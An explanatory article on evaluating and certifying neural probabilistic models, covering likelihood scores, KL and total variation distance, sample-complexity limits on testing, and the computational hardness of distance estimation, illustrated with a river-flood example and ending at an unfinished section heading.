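# Checking the fit of neural probabilistic models before high-stakes use

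## What neural probabilistic models are and what certifying one would mean

A neural probabilistic model is a neural network that represents a probability distribution. A model of next year's highest river level gives a probability for every range of levels instead of a single prediction, or it generates random levels, with each range appearing about as often as it should in reality. People use such probabilities to decide, for example, how high to build a flood barrier or whether a patient's readings call for treatment.

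The monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the common set-up. The modeller has a finite sample of data from an unknown distribution, and training adjusts the network's parameters to bring the model's distribution as close as possible to the unknown one. Finding out how close it came is hard, partly because "close" has several meanings that people easily confuse.

### Densities, scores and distances

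A river level can take any value on a scale, so the probability of a peak of exactly 4.2137 metres is zero. A model of river levels therefore gives a density, which is probability per metre. The area under the density curve between 4 and 5 metres is the probability that the year's peak falls in that range. The log-likelihood of an observation is the natural logarithm of the density the model gives it, measured in nats. One extra nat means a density about 2.72 times as high. To score a model, an analyst averages the log-likelihood over observations not used in training.

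Two measures of distance between distributions recur throughout this subject. The KL divergence from the data's distribution to the model's is

KL(data || model) = average of [log p_data(x) − log p_model(x)], with x drawn from the data.

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The order of the arguments matters. Suppose floods come in 1% of years and a model gives them zero probability. KL(data || model) is then infinite, while KL(model || data) is only about 0.01 nats, because it averages over the model's own samples, which never include a flood.

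Total variation distance, a simpler measure, is the largest gap, over all events, between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For the flood-free model it is 0.01. *A Framework for Improving the Reliability of Black-box Variational Inference* (2022) uses Pinsker's inequality, which links total variation distance to KL divergence, to show that the error in the probability of landing in any interval is at most the square root of KL/2.

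*The Principles of Diffusion Models* shows that training by maximum likelihood is equivalent to minimising KL(data || model). The average of log p_data in the formula above does not depend on the model, so raising the average score by one nat lowers the divergence by one nat. But nobody can compute the average of log p_data, because it requires the true density. A score of −1.3 nats can therefore be used to compare a model with others, but not to determine how far any of them is from the true distribution.

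### The model families

Autoregressive models cut an observation into parts and predict each part from the ones before it. The probability of the whole is the product p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · p(x₃|x₁,x₂) · …, so its logarithm is a sum that a computer can evaluate exactly. According to *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025), nearly all large language models follow this design, with pieces of text as the parts.

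Normalizing flows also give exact densities. A flow draws a point u from a simple distribution, usually a bell curve, and passes it through an invertible function to get x. To find the density at x, one runs the function backwards to recover u and corrects for stretching. In one dimension, if the function doubles lengths around u, the density at x is half the density at u. In many dimensions, the correction uses the determinant of the function's matrix of derivatives. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) explains this determinant as the relative change in volume of a small neighbourhood. This method limits designers to functions they can invert.

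A variational autoencoder (VAE) models each observation x as depending on an unobserved, or latent, variable z. The prior p(z) is the distribution of z before observing x. A neural network called the decoder maps each value of z to a distribution p(x|z) over observations. We can easily generate data by drawing z from the prior and then x from p(x|z). Computing p(x) for a given observation is hard because it requires integrating over all values of z, and this integral has no formula when the decoder is a neural network. The posterior p(z|x), the distribution of z given x, cannot be computed exactly for the same reason. A VAE therefore uses a second network, the encoder, to produce an approximate posterior q(z|x).

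Diffusion models learn to remove noise. The usual training method, which Chen (2026) describes in *How Generative Models Generate*, is to mix a real observation with a known amount of random noise, train a network to predict the noise from the mixture, and repeat at many noise levels. To generate a sample, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step. The widely used training loss is the squared error of the noise prediction, which is not a log-likelihood. The user gets samples whose distribution depends on the sampler and its step sizes as well as on the network.

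Neural posterior estimators infer which values of a simulator's unknown parameters θ could have produced a real measurement. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, illustrate the method with a thrown ball. They drew 1,000 throwing angles from a prior over plausible angles and simulated the distance for each, with random tailwind and measurement error. They then trained a flow to give high density to the angle that produced each distance. For a throw of 13 metres, the resulting posterior has two humps, because a low throw and a high one can both land there. Training uses no real measurements, so the inferred parameters may be badly wrong if the simulator cannot reproduce reality. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) reports that the posteriors are also often overconfident when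 simulations are scarce.

### The VAE's bound and its gap

Since a VAE's log-likelihood is out of reach, training maximises a substitute, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

ELBO(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) || p(z)).

E_q means the average over values of z drawn from the encoder. The reconstruction term, on the left, is high when the decoder gives x a high density at those values. The KL term subtracts the number of nats by which the encoder's output diverges from the prior.

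Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, derive the gap between this bound and the log-likelihood in a few lines. The quantity log p(x) does not involve z, so averaging it over q(z|x) changes nothing. By Bayes' rule p(x) equals p(x,z)/p(z|x). Multiply and divide by q(z|x), split the logarithm, and the result is

log p(x) = E_q[log p(x,z) − log q(z|x)] + E_q[log q(z|x) − log p(z|x)].

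If we write p(x,z) as p(x|z)p(z), the left-hand average becomes the ELBO. The right-hand average is KL(q(z|x) || p(z|x)), which cannot be negative. The ELBO is therefore lower than the log-likelihood by exactly the divergence between the encoder's output and the true posterior.

In a toy example, z is "wet year" or "dry year", each with prior probability 0.5, and the decoder assigns a high river peak a probability of 0.4 in a wet year and 0.1 in a dry one. A high peak then has probability 0.25, which is a log-likelihood of −1.386 nats, and the posterior probability of a wet year given a high peak is 0.8. An encoder that returns 0.8 for a high peak attains an ELBO equal to the log-likelihood. If the encoder returns 0.5 whatever the peak, the ELBO falls to −1.609 nats, and the gap of 0.223 nats is the KL divergence from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2).

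A low ELBO can reflect either a poor model of the data or a poor encoder, and training can make the model worse in order to reduce the encoder's error. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks*, rewrite the training goal as minimising KL(data || model) plus the average encoder gap. They prove that the best attainable ELBO can belong to a model with the wrong data distribution, even when the networks are flexible enough to represent the right one. This happens when the usual Gaussian encoder cannot match the true posterior for much of the data and no other decoder yields the same data with simpler posteriors. The resulting errors can affect the quantity a risk assessor wants, such as the noise variance. On synthetic data with a true noise variance of 0.01, a VAE that learned the variance along with its other parameters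 estimated it as 0.020.

### Four things that "the model fits" can mean

When someone reports that a model fits, they may mean only that its average score on held-out data is good. They may instead mean that its whole distribution is close to the real one, that it gives the right probabilities to the events a decision depends on, or that its inference is right for each separate input. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and an invented example shows the harm this can do.

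A town records its river's highest level each year. Suppose the true distribution of these peaks is a bell curve with mean 4 metres and standard deviation 0.86 metres, so the river passes 6 metres in 1% of years. Two models estimate this distribution. The thin-tailed model matches its shape on each side of 6 metres but gives peaks above 6 metres a hundredth of their true probability. The wide model is a bell curve with the correct mean and a standard deviation that is 25% too large.

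| Distribution | Average log-likelihood (nats) | Total variation distance from truth | Probability of a peak above 6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | −1.268 | 0 | 1% |
| Thin-tailed model | −1.304 | 0.0099 | 0.01% |
| Wide model | −1.311 | 0.11 | 3.1% |

The thin-tailed model has the better average score and is much closer to the true distribution overall, with none of its probabilities off by even one percentage point. But relying on it leaves the town at greater risk of flooding. Engineers who trust it will expect a 6-metre barrier to fail once in 10,000 years, but the river will top it about once in 100 years. Over the barrier's 50-year life, the chance of a flood is 39%, compared with the model's estimate of 0.5%.

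More careful scoring would not reliably have caught this. A 50-year test record has a 0.61 probability of containing no peak above 6 metres, and on every such record the thin-tailed model scores higher than the true distribution, because it has moved a little probability from floods to ordinary years. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the average score does not solve the problem either. The thin-tailed model's divergence of 0.036 nats guarantees only that its probabilities are within 0.13 of the right ones, which is too loose a bound for an event whose probability is 0.01. Guaranteeing that probability to within half a percentage point this way would require a divergence below 0.00005 nats.

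The town needs a model whose probabilities give the right expected losses. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) formally defines this requirement, which is that a decision maker should be able to compute the expected loss of a decision rule correctly from the predictions alone. Suppose a flood costs 200 million and a higher barrier, which would prevent it, costs 500,000 a year. The higher barrier looks like a waste under the thin-tailed model, which puts the expected flood loss at 20,000 a year when the true figure is 2 million.

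Weather forecasters call a forecast calibrated when events happen as often as it predicts. A forecast can be calibrated overall but not for extremes, so *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) introduces a separate notion of calibration for them. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) warns that prediction intervals can also have good coverage overall and still be untrustworthy for extreme events. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, concludes more generally that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety.

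Correct inference for each input is a further requirement, which a model can fail even if it gets the flood frequency exactly right. Suppose a fifth of winters bring heavy snow, after which the chance of a flood is 4.2%, while after other winters it is 0.2%. The overall rate is 1%. A model that predicts 1% every spring is perfectly calibrated, but its prediction is off by a factor of four or five every year. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) makes the same distinction with two calibrated predictors, of which only the true posterior is informative.

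For a VAE, the inputs are observations x and the inferences are about the latent variable z. In *Statistical Model Criticism of Variational Auto-Encoders*, Barkhof and Aziz (2022) therefore ask separately whether the model fits the data, whether its posterior is useful to a practitioner, and whether the encoder and decoder describe the same joint distribution. Held-out log-likelihood addresses only the first question, and only on average. It can look good even when the posterior has collapsed, meaning that z carries no information about x.

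### Why looking at samples is not enough

A quick way to check an image model is to generate samples and look at them, since people are very good at spotting errors such as a face with three ears. However, *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) explains that the look of the samples and the log-likelihood are largely independent in high dimensions, though visual inspection can work well in low dimensions. Its simplest counterexample is a lookup table of training images, which produces convincing samples because they are real pictures, but has a poor log-likelihood on new images. A viewer would also struggle to notice that a model produces only a small fraction of all plausible images, because nobody can look at more than a tiny share of them.

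Errors in numerical data are harder to spot than a face with three ears. Yacoby and colleagues point out that researchers rely on "gut checks" for images and text, and that these checks no longer apply in medical or financial settings, where even experts find the raw features hard to read. For example, synthetic patient records could contain plausible values for potassium and for creatinine, a marker of kidney function, but fail to reproduce the tendency of both to rise together in kidney failure. A doctor reading down the columns would see nothing wrong. A scatter plot of the two columns would show the fault, but someone would have to think to draw it. Forty measurements make 780 such pairs, and some faults show only in combinations of three or more measurements.

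Inspecting samples fails even for the river, which has just one measurement. Two hundred samples from the true distribution contain two floods on average, but 13% of the time they contain none, so 200 samples without a flood from the thin-tailed model would not look suspicious.

### What a certificate would have to state

Certifying a model means asserting one of the four claims and specifying which probabilities or inferences it covers, how large an error it allows, which inputs and data sources it applies to, and with what confidence it holds. One claim of this kind is that the model's probability for a peak above 6 metres is within a factor of two of the true probability. A reported score of −1.304 nats is a measurement rather than a claim of this kind.

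*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, describes two strong forms of such an assurance. One is a formal proof that the system meets its specification for all inputs. The other is a sound upper bound on the probability that it violates the specification. Both hold relative to a world model, an explicit description of the environment, and are only as reliable as that description. A bound for the river model might assume that future peaks follow the same distribution as past ones, and a new dam upstream would invalidate it.

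Testing gives weaker assurance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that if a car drives a million miles without intervention, one may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles on similar roads. Even that is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without failing. The conclusion also no longer holds if other drivers start to behave differently around such cars.

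People who approve models for high-stakes use would like a worst-case guarantee, one that holds for every data source in a stated class. For the town, that class would have to include rivers that behave alike in ordinary years and differ only above 6 metres, and no finite set of tests can cover them all.

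## Why no finite set of tests certifies the worst case

Tests often miss rare events. McAllester and Stratos (2020) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that if an event has a probability of at most 1/N, then N independent samples all miss it with a probability of at least 1/4 (their "outlier risk lemma").

If an event has probability at most 1/N, each sample misses it with probability at least 1 − 1/N, so N independent samples all miss it with probability at least (1 − 1/N)^N. This bound is 1/4 when N is 2 and rises towards 1/e, about 37%, as N grows. A century of records therefore has about a 37% chance of containing no once-in-a-century flood. A thousand years of records would be about as likely to contain no once-in-a-thousand-years flood, so collecting more data only shifts the problem to rarer events.

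### How a rare region can hide a huge error

As with the flood-free model, wrongly ruling out a rare event barely changes total variation distance but makes KL(data || model) infinite. If the model instead gives the event a tiny positive probability, the divergence can still be arbitrarily large.

Take a data source that a model fits perfectly, and pick a region to which the model gives a tiny probability m. Now contaminate the source, so that each observation has a 1/N chance of coming from the region and otherwise comes from the old source. The divergence used to be zero. It now satisfies

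KL(data || model) ≥ (1/N) · [log(1/m) − log N − 1].

Let N be 100,000 and m be e^(−10,000,000). Then log(1/m) is 10,000,000 and log N is 11.5, so the contamination adds about 100 nats. A smaller m would add more, without limit. Yet a test set of 100,000 observations has a 37% chance of containing none from the region, and the model then scores exactly as well as it would on the source it fits perfectly.

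Probabilities this small arise easily in high dimensions. Suppose a model treats the million pixels of a photograph as independent and normally distributed. It gives a probability of about e^(−10,000,000) to all of them lying more than 4.1 standard deviations from their means, but this might happen in one photograph in 100,000 because the camera was pointed at the sun.

No other test avoids this problem. Suppose a biased coin flip determines whether each observation comes from the old source or from the region. When all N observations come from the old source, the test set has the same distribution as one from the uncontaminated source, so every procedure gives the same results on both. Consider a procedure that certifies that KL(data || model) is below 50 nats and may be wrong at most 5% of the time, whatever the source. If it certifies the model with probability g on the old source, where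 the model is perfect, then it certifies the model with probability at least 0.37g on the contaminated source, where the certificate is false. This second probability can be at most 5%, so g can be at most 14%.

Rarer contamination makes this worse. Suppose the region accounts for one observation in 10 million and m is e^(−1,000,000,000). The divergence is again about 100 nats, but now 99% of test sets miss the region, and g can be at most 5.05%, barely more than the 5% achieved by ignoring the data and issuing certificates at random one time in twenty.

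A modeller can block this construction by giving the model's probabilities a minimum, for instance by mixing in 1% of a uniform distribution over all possible outcomes. The log loss (the negative log-likelihood) then has a maximum, F. McAllester and Stratos show that the average loss on N observations lies within F · √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For data made of 30 yes-or-no variables, this mixture gives an F of 25.4 nats, and 100,000 observations are enough to estimate the average loss to within 0.11 nats with 95% confidence. If F were 10,000,000 nats, the margin with the same number of observations would be about 43,000 nats.

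The floor makes the average log loss trustworthy, but the divergence is that loss minus the entropy of the data. The entropy is the average of −log p_data, which is unknown. Certifying that the divergence is small therefore requires a guaranteed lower bound on the entropy, and McAllester and Stratos prove that such bounds cannot be large either.

### Why a large divergence is also hard to prove

Their theorem about KL divergence concerns the opposite claim, that two distributions are far apart, and it takes the arguments in the opposite order. KL(model || data) is large when the model often generates things that the data source almost never produces. Suppose an analyst knows the model's distribution completely, has N samples from the source, and uses them to compute a lower bound on KL(model || data). If the method guarantees a valid bound with probability at least 1 − δ for every model and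 every source, then with probability at least 1 − 4δ the bound is below ln N. With 100,000 samples, that limit is 11.5 nats, however bad the model is.

The proof again modifies the source, this time by drawing from the model 1/N of the time and from the original source otherwise. The new source gives every event at least 1/N of the probability that the model gives it, so the log ratio, and hence the divergence, is at most ln N. By the outlier risk lemma, there is at least a 1/4 chance that N samples from the new source all come from the original source. A procedure that must not overstate the divergence for the new source therefore cannot often report more than ln N for the original.

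Tests can still reject a bad model, since a certified divergence of even 5 nats would be enough. But the theorem rules out measuring how bad the model is. Certifying a divergence of 100 nats in this direction would take at least e^100 samples, or about 3 × 10^43.

The limit matters more for mutual information, the average number of nats of information that one variable gives about another. A VAE with full posterior collapse has zero mutual information between x and z, so a guaranteed positive lower bound would rule out full collapse. McAllester and Stratos consider any procedure that gives a lower bound with 99% confidence for every distribution. They prove that, with N ≥ 50 samples, the bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%. For 100,000 samples that limit is about 28 nats, and certifying 100 nats would take about 4 × 10^20 samples.

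The entropy theorem has nearly the same form, and it shows that the floor on the model's probabilities is not enough to certify a small divergence. Suppose that images have an entropy of 500 nats and a model's average log loss on them is 510 nats, so the true divergence is 10 nats. With 100,000 images, a guaranteed lower bound on the entropy will usually be no higher than about 28 nats. Subtracting that bound from the loss certifies only that the divergence is below about 480 nats.

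Good estimates are still possible without guarantees. McAllester and Stratos compared several estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables whose true mutual information was 106 nats, using 128 samples at each training step. Contrastive predictive coding returned 4.85 nats, which is ln 128, the most it can return with 128 samples. MINE, a neural estimator, returned 35. Their own method, which fits one model of x alone and one of x given y and subtracts the second's log loss from the first's, returned 104. But they had tuned every method using the correct answer, and the difference in log losses is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound. They also found an error in the published proof that MINE needs only a modest number of samples. The proof applied a standard inequality to a bounded quantity, but MINE averages the exponential of that quantity, and rare events can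 dominate that average.

### What a run without failures establishes

Evaluators are in a better position if they can name the dangerous event in advance, because they can then bound its probability. Suppose a model fails with unknown probability p on each of n independent trials, and no failures occur. The probability of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting it to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. Any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

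To show that a failure has a probability below one in a million, a tester needs 3 million trials without a failure. At one simulated trial per second, that takes five weeks. If a hospital model can be tested only on real patients, at 100 patients a day, it takes 82 years. If one trial fails, the tester needs 4.7 million trials in total.

Good models can also fail this test. A model that fails once in a million trials on average has a 5% chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure, as intended. A model that fails half as often should pass, but has only a 22% chance of doing so. To pass three times out of four, a model has to fail about a tenth as often as the standard allows.

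Fifty years without a flood would put an upper bound of 5.8% on the town's annual flood probability. If each flood costs 200 million, the expected loss could be anywhere from nothing to 11.6 million a year, so the town cannot decide from the record alone whether to spend 500,000 a year on the higher barrier. Confirming the thin-tailed model's figure of 0.01% would take about 30,000 flood-free years.

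The rule assumes very little about the data source except that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three million video frames from one afternoon's drive amount to far fewer than 3 million independent trials. Someone must also be able to recognise a failure when it happens, and a slightly wrong posterior is much harder to recognise than a flood.

The number of trials needed grows slowly with the number of events covered. For 1,000 events named in advance, the 3 in the rule becomes ln 20,000, or 9.9, and the bounds hold for all the events together with 95% confidence. But a distribution over K outcomes has 2^K events, since every set of outcomes is an event. The logarithm of 2^K is 0.69K, so covering them all this way takes a number of trials proportional to K.

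### Rejecting a distant model and accepting a close one

Total variation distance covers every event at once. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studies how many samples it takes to test this distance directly, given a known model and an unknown data source over K outcomes. It considers two versions of the problem. In identity testing, the test must pass a model that equals the source exactly and reject one whose distance from the source is at least ε. In tolerant testing, it must pass every model within a small distance ε₁ and reject every model beyond a larger distance ε₂.

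Identity testing over K outcomes takes about √K/ε² samples to detect a total variation distance of ε, far fewer than K, because it can use repeated outcomes as evidence. Suppose a model makes all 1.07 billion combinations of thirty yes-or-no variables equally likely. If the model is right, 200,000 records should contain about 19 matching pairs. If the real source uses only half of the combinations, equally often, the expected number is about 37. An analyst can therefore reject a model at total variation distance 0.5 from the truth after seeing fewer than one in 5,000 of the possible combinations.

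Every trained model is slightly wrong, and an identity test guarantees nothing about a model that is close to the source but not equal to it. The test may reject a model for a harmless error, and will do so given enough data. Canonne and colleagues note that statisticians have long criticised tests of exact equality, since measurement error alone makes exact equality unrealistic. Someone approving models wants a test that reliably passes the good ones, which requires tolerant testing. Tolerant testing takes about K/log K samples when ε₁ is half of ε₂.

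| Yes-or-no variables | Possible outcomes K | Identity testing, √K | Tolerant testing, K/ln K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 33,000 | 52 million |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁸ |

These figures omit constants and the dependence on ε₁ and ε₂, so they are only orders of magnitude. A patient record with a hundred yes-or-no entries is modest, but even the test that needs fewer samples would require over 100,000 such records for every person alive. Measurements on a continuous scale have infinitely many outcomes, so no number of samples is enough for them without further assumptions.

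Canonne and colleagues worked out what happens between the two extremes. Up to a logarithmic factor, the number of samples is

√K/ε₂² + (K/log K) · max(ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²).

With 30 variables and a rejection threshold ε₂ of 0.1, again omitting constants, a test of exact equality needs about 3.3 million samples. Allowing an error of 0.001 raises this to 8 million, 0.01 to 55 million, and 0.05 to 1.3 billion, which is more than the number of outcomes. The test can allow an error of only about 0.00003 without needing more samples.

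These sample sizes are for the hardest models to test, those that spread their probability evenly. Canonne and colleagues also give a version of the formula for a particular model, in which the number of samples needed depends on how many outcomes hold most of the model's probability. If a few thousand kinds of patient account for nearly everything a model generates, testing it takes far fewer samples. Practical two-sample tests also reduce the number needed by looking only for certain kinds of difference.

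### Computing the distance between two known distributions

Even if an analyst had exact formulas for both the model and the data source, the total variation distance between them could be hard to compute. This distance is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. For 100 yes-or-no variables, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms. If the variables are independent under both distributions, KL divergence is the sum of 100 separate divergences, one for each variable. Total variation distance can't be split up this way, and Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete* that computing it exactly is #P-complete even in this simplest case. The class #P contains problems that ask how many solutions a puzzle has, where any one solution is easy to check. A fast algorithm for a #P-complete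 problem would give fast algorithms for the whole class.

The proof starts from the problem of counting the subsets of a list of whole numbers that multiply to a given target. For the list 2, 3, 6 and the target 6, the answer is two, because 2 × 3 works and so does 6 alone. Each number a in the list is given an independent variable that equals 1 with probability a/(1 + a) and 0 otherwise, so the probabilities here are 2/3, 3/4 and 6/7. The probability of any outcome is then the product of the numbers whose variables equal 1, divided by 84, so the solutions are exactly the outcomes with probability 6/84.

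The proof then builds a second distribution whose distance from the first equals the total amount by which outcomes' probabilities exceed 6/84. Outcomes with probability exactly 6/84 add nothing to this distance. A slight change to both distributions makes each of these outcomes add the same small, known amount without changing the rest of the total. The number of solutions is the increase in distance divided by that amount. Anyone who could compute these distances quickly could therefore solve the puzzle quickly, even for long lists.

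Few people need the exact distance, and an approximation is often easy to get by averaging max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)) over outcomes x drawn from the distribution P. Because this quantity always lies between 0 and 1, the average of 100,000 draws is within about 0.004 of the true distance with 95% confidence. The method works for any two models that provide both samples and exact probabilities, such as two autoregressive models or two normalizing flows. It doesn't work for comparing a model with reality, because the probability that the real source gives to x is unknown.

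The method also fails for models that provide only samples, such as a typical diffusion model. *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* (Bhattacharyya, Meel and colleagues, 2023) reviews results on distributions produced by feeding random bits into an arbitrary circuit, which is also how a neural generator on a computer works. For such distributions, even approximating the total variation distance to within a fixed margin is as hard as a class of problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable. A particular generator may be easier to analyse than the worst circuit.

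A fixed margin is also useless when the distance itself is tiny, so an analyst may want an answer within, say, 10% of the distance. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that computing one is NP-hard for Bayes nets, models in which each variable depends directly on only a few others, even when no variable depends directly on more than two. The proof builds two nets that choose a logical formula's inputs at random and differ only in one final variable, and only when the inputs satisfy the formula. Deciding whether the nets differ at all therefore means deciding whether the formula has a solution. If the formula has 100 inputs and exactly one combination satisfies it, the distance is 2^(−101). A difference this rare hardly matters if inputs arrive at random, but it could matter a great deal if an adversary chooses them.

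More structure can make the problem tractable again. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction*, Bhattacharyya, Cormode and colleagues (September 2026) gave an algorithm for mixtures of product distributions, in which a hidden category, such as a type of patient, is drawn first and the variables are independent within each category. The algorithm adds one variable at a time and keeps a small weighted selection of partial outcomes, chosen so that the total absolute difference between the two distributions stays nearly the same whatever the remaining variables contribute. Its running time is polynomial in the number of variables and categories, whereas earlier methods took time exponential in the number of categories. The result also covers some larger families of models and has a computer-checked proof. The algorithm needs the parameters of both distributions, so it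 can compare two fitted models but not a model with raw data.

The difficulty of the hard cases became less certain in October 2026. Many researchers had taken NP-hardness and #P-hardness as signs that a problem needs exponential time, partly because of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, deciding whether some assignment of yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of three-variable conditions (3-SAT) takes time exponential in the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a faster algorithm from OpenAI that refutes the hypothesis. That algorithm also counts the solutions, as does the one in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). NP-hardness and #P-hardness are therefore no longer good reasons to expect exponential time.

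The hardness results still hold, because their proofs never used the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). A polynomial-time algorithm for exact total variation distance would still give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in #P, and nobody has found such an algorithm. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow notes that P versus NP remains open and that OpenAI's new algorithm does not speed up problems such as Subset Sum, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. In practice nothing has changed for people who check models. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that a computer could store.

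### Assumptions that escape the limits

The sampling limits in this section apply to procedures that must work for every distribution, and nobody needs a guarantee that broad. The contaminated sources are contrived, and a hydrologist can rule out most of them. McAllester and Stratos acknowledge that a bound designed for a narrower class of distributions may escape their limits. But anyone who relies on such a bound must show that the real source belongs to that class.

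Assuming a shape for the tail can narrow an estimate without any observations from the tail. Suppose the town's engineers assume that annual peaks follow a bell curve. A 50-year record whose mean and spread match the true values then puts the annual probability of passing 6 metres between roughly 0.2% and 3.7%, even if the record contains no flood. This range is narrower than the 0 to 5.8% that the zero-failure rule allows, but all of the extra precision comes from the assumed shape above 6 metres, where a flood-free record has no observations. If ice jams raised the true flood rate to 5% without changing ordinary years, 8% of 50-year records would still be flood-free, and the engineers would compute the same range from them, which excludes the true rate.

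Smoothness is the assumption that the density changes gradually, so that an observation is informative about nearby values. It rules out narrow spikes and lets an analyst divide each measurement's range into, say, ten cells. One measurement then has ten possible outcomes, which take few samples to test, but 40 measurements have 10⁴⁰, and tolerant testing again requires more samples than anyone could collect. A smooth density can also have a low, broad bump far from the rest of the data, which is enough for the contamination argument to apply. Real data are often not smooth. A river gauge that sticks at one level produces a spike, as does a database that records missing readings as 999.

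Knowing the structure of the source helps most in high dimensions. An analyst who knows that 100 yes-or-no variables are independent has to estimate only 100 probabilities instead of 10³⁰, and about 10,000 records may be enough. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe how earlier researchers used this idea to build efficient distance estimators for Bayes nets, for multivariate bell curves and for Ising models, in which variables influence each other in pairs.

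But independence is hard to verify. Suppose 99 entries of a record are independent fair coin flips and the last entry is 1 exactly when an odd number of the others are. Any 99 of the 100 entries then behave as independent fair coins, so a search for dependence among pairs, triples or even groups of 99 would find nothing. Yet the source is at total variation distance 0.5 from the model in which all 100 entries are independent. An analyst who suspected this rule could confirm it with a few dozen records.

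Even the zero-failure rule relies on the assumption that future cases come from the same source as the tests. So does conformal prediction, a method that adds guaranteed average coverage to almost any model. The test data can expose some violations of these assumptions, but they cannot confirm what happens in regions they never reached. Evidence about those regions has to come from elsewhere, which for the river might be flood marks on old buildings, sediment from before the gauge existed, or a physical limit on how much rain can fall on the valley in a day.

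## What likelihood scores show and what they hide

The first check on a trained model is usually its average log-likelihood on held-out data. The number means little by itself, so the analyst should score some simple models on the same data. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) recommends two baselines. One is a multivariate Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, which describes how each pair of measurements varies together. The other is probabilistic PCA, which keeps only the main directions of variation. If a neural network scores below either, there is little reason to trust its probabilities.

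The comparison is fair only if all the models use the same units and treat noise in the same way. *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (Wu, Burda and colleagues, 2016) reports an estimated 991 nats on images of handwritten digits for a VAE that assumed equal noise in every pixel. Another VAE, which could vary the noise, reached at least 2,200. Such a model can gain hundreds of nats just by assigning very little noise to the pixels at the border, which are always close to zero. Whole-number data cause a similar problem, because a density model can raise its score without limit by putting ever narrower spikes on the whole numbers. Theis and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to each value before training and testing.

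The average can hide a group that the model describes badly. Suppose a hospital holds out the records of 2,000 patients, 100 of them children, and a neural model scores an average of 3 nats higher than the bell-curve baseline per adult but 12 nats lower per child. Its average over all 2,000 patients is still 2.25 nats higher. If the score differences for children have a standard deviation of 5 nats, the standard error of their average is 0.5 nats, so chance can't explain the deficit. The analyst should compute the score difference separately for every group that matters to the decision.

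The next step is to read the records with the lowest scores, which may contain typing errors or describe a kind of patient the model fits poorly. To judge whether those scores are too low, the analyst can generate 2,000 records from the model and score them too. If the model is right, the real and generated scores have the same distribution, and the chance that 30 real patients all score below the lowest generated record is less than one in a billion. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* recommends a similar comparison, between the average scores of samples and training data. These steps provide little evidence about events that hardly appear in the held-out data, such as the town's floods.

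### A good score for a model that emits noise

Theis and colleagues give an example, which they credit to van den Oord and Dambre, of how little a log-likelihood can reveal about a model's samples. Take a good image model with density p and build a second model that uses it only 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, the second model emits static, with density q. Its density at any image x is

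0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x) ≥ 0.01 p(x),

so its log-likelihood is lower than the good model's by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats.

A loss of 4.61 nats is small for an image model. Wu and colleagues trained two generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The researchers could not tell the two networks' samples apart by eye, but the log-likelihoods differed by almost 300 nats. According to Theis and colleagues, the differences between models are in the thousands for the 32-by-32 colour images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs of animals and vehicles. For the river, which has a single measurement and an average score of −1.27 nats, a loss of 4.61 would be obvious.

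The same arithmetic applies to less extreme faults. One of Wu and colleagues' networks produced 37 ones and a single two among 100 digits. They calculate that getting the digit frequencies wrong by a factor of 10 lowers the log-likelihood by at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A model of patient records could make a disease ten times too rare and lose no more than that.

If a model generates static, scoring its own samples will reveal it. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so an image of pure static has a log-likelihood of about −17,000 nats, while a good model gives real photographs about −7,400.

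But the model that emits static may still be useful for filling in missing pixels in a photograph. When most of the photograph is visible, the good component gives the visible part a far higher density than the static does. This outweighs the prior odds of 99 to 1 in favor of static, so the predictions are almost exactly those of the good model. Theis and colleagues conclude that people should evaluate a generative model directly on its intended task.

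### Estimating the score of a latent-variable model

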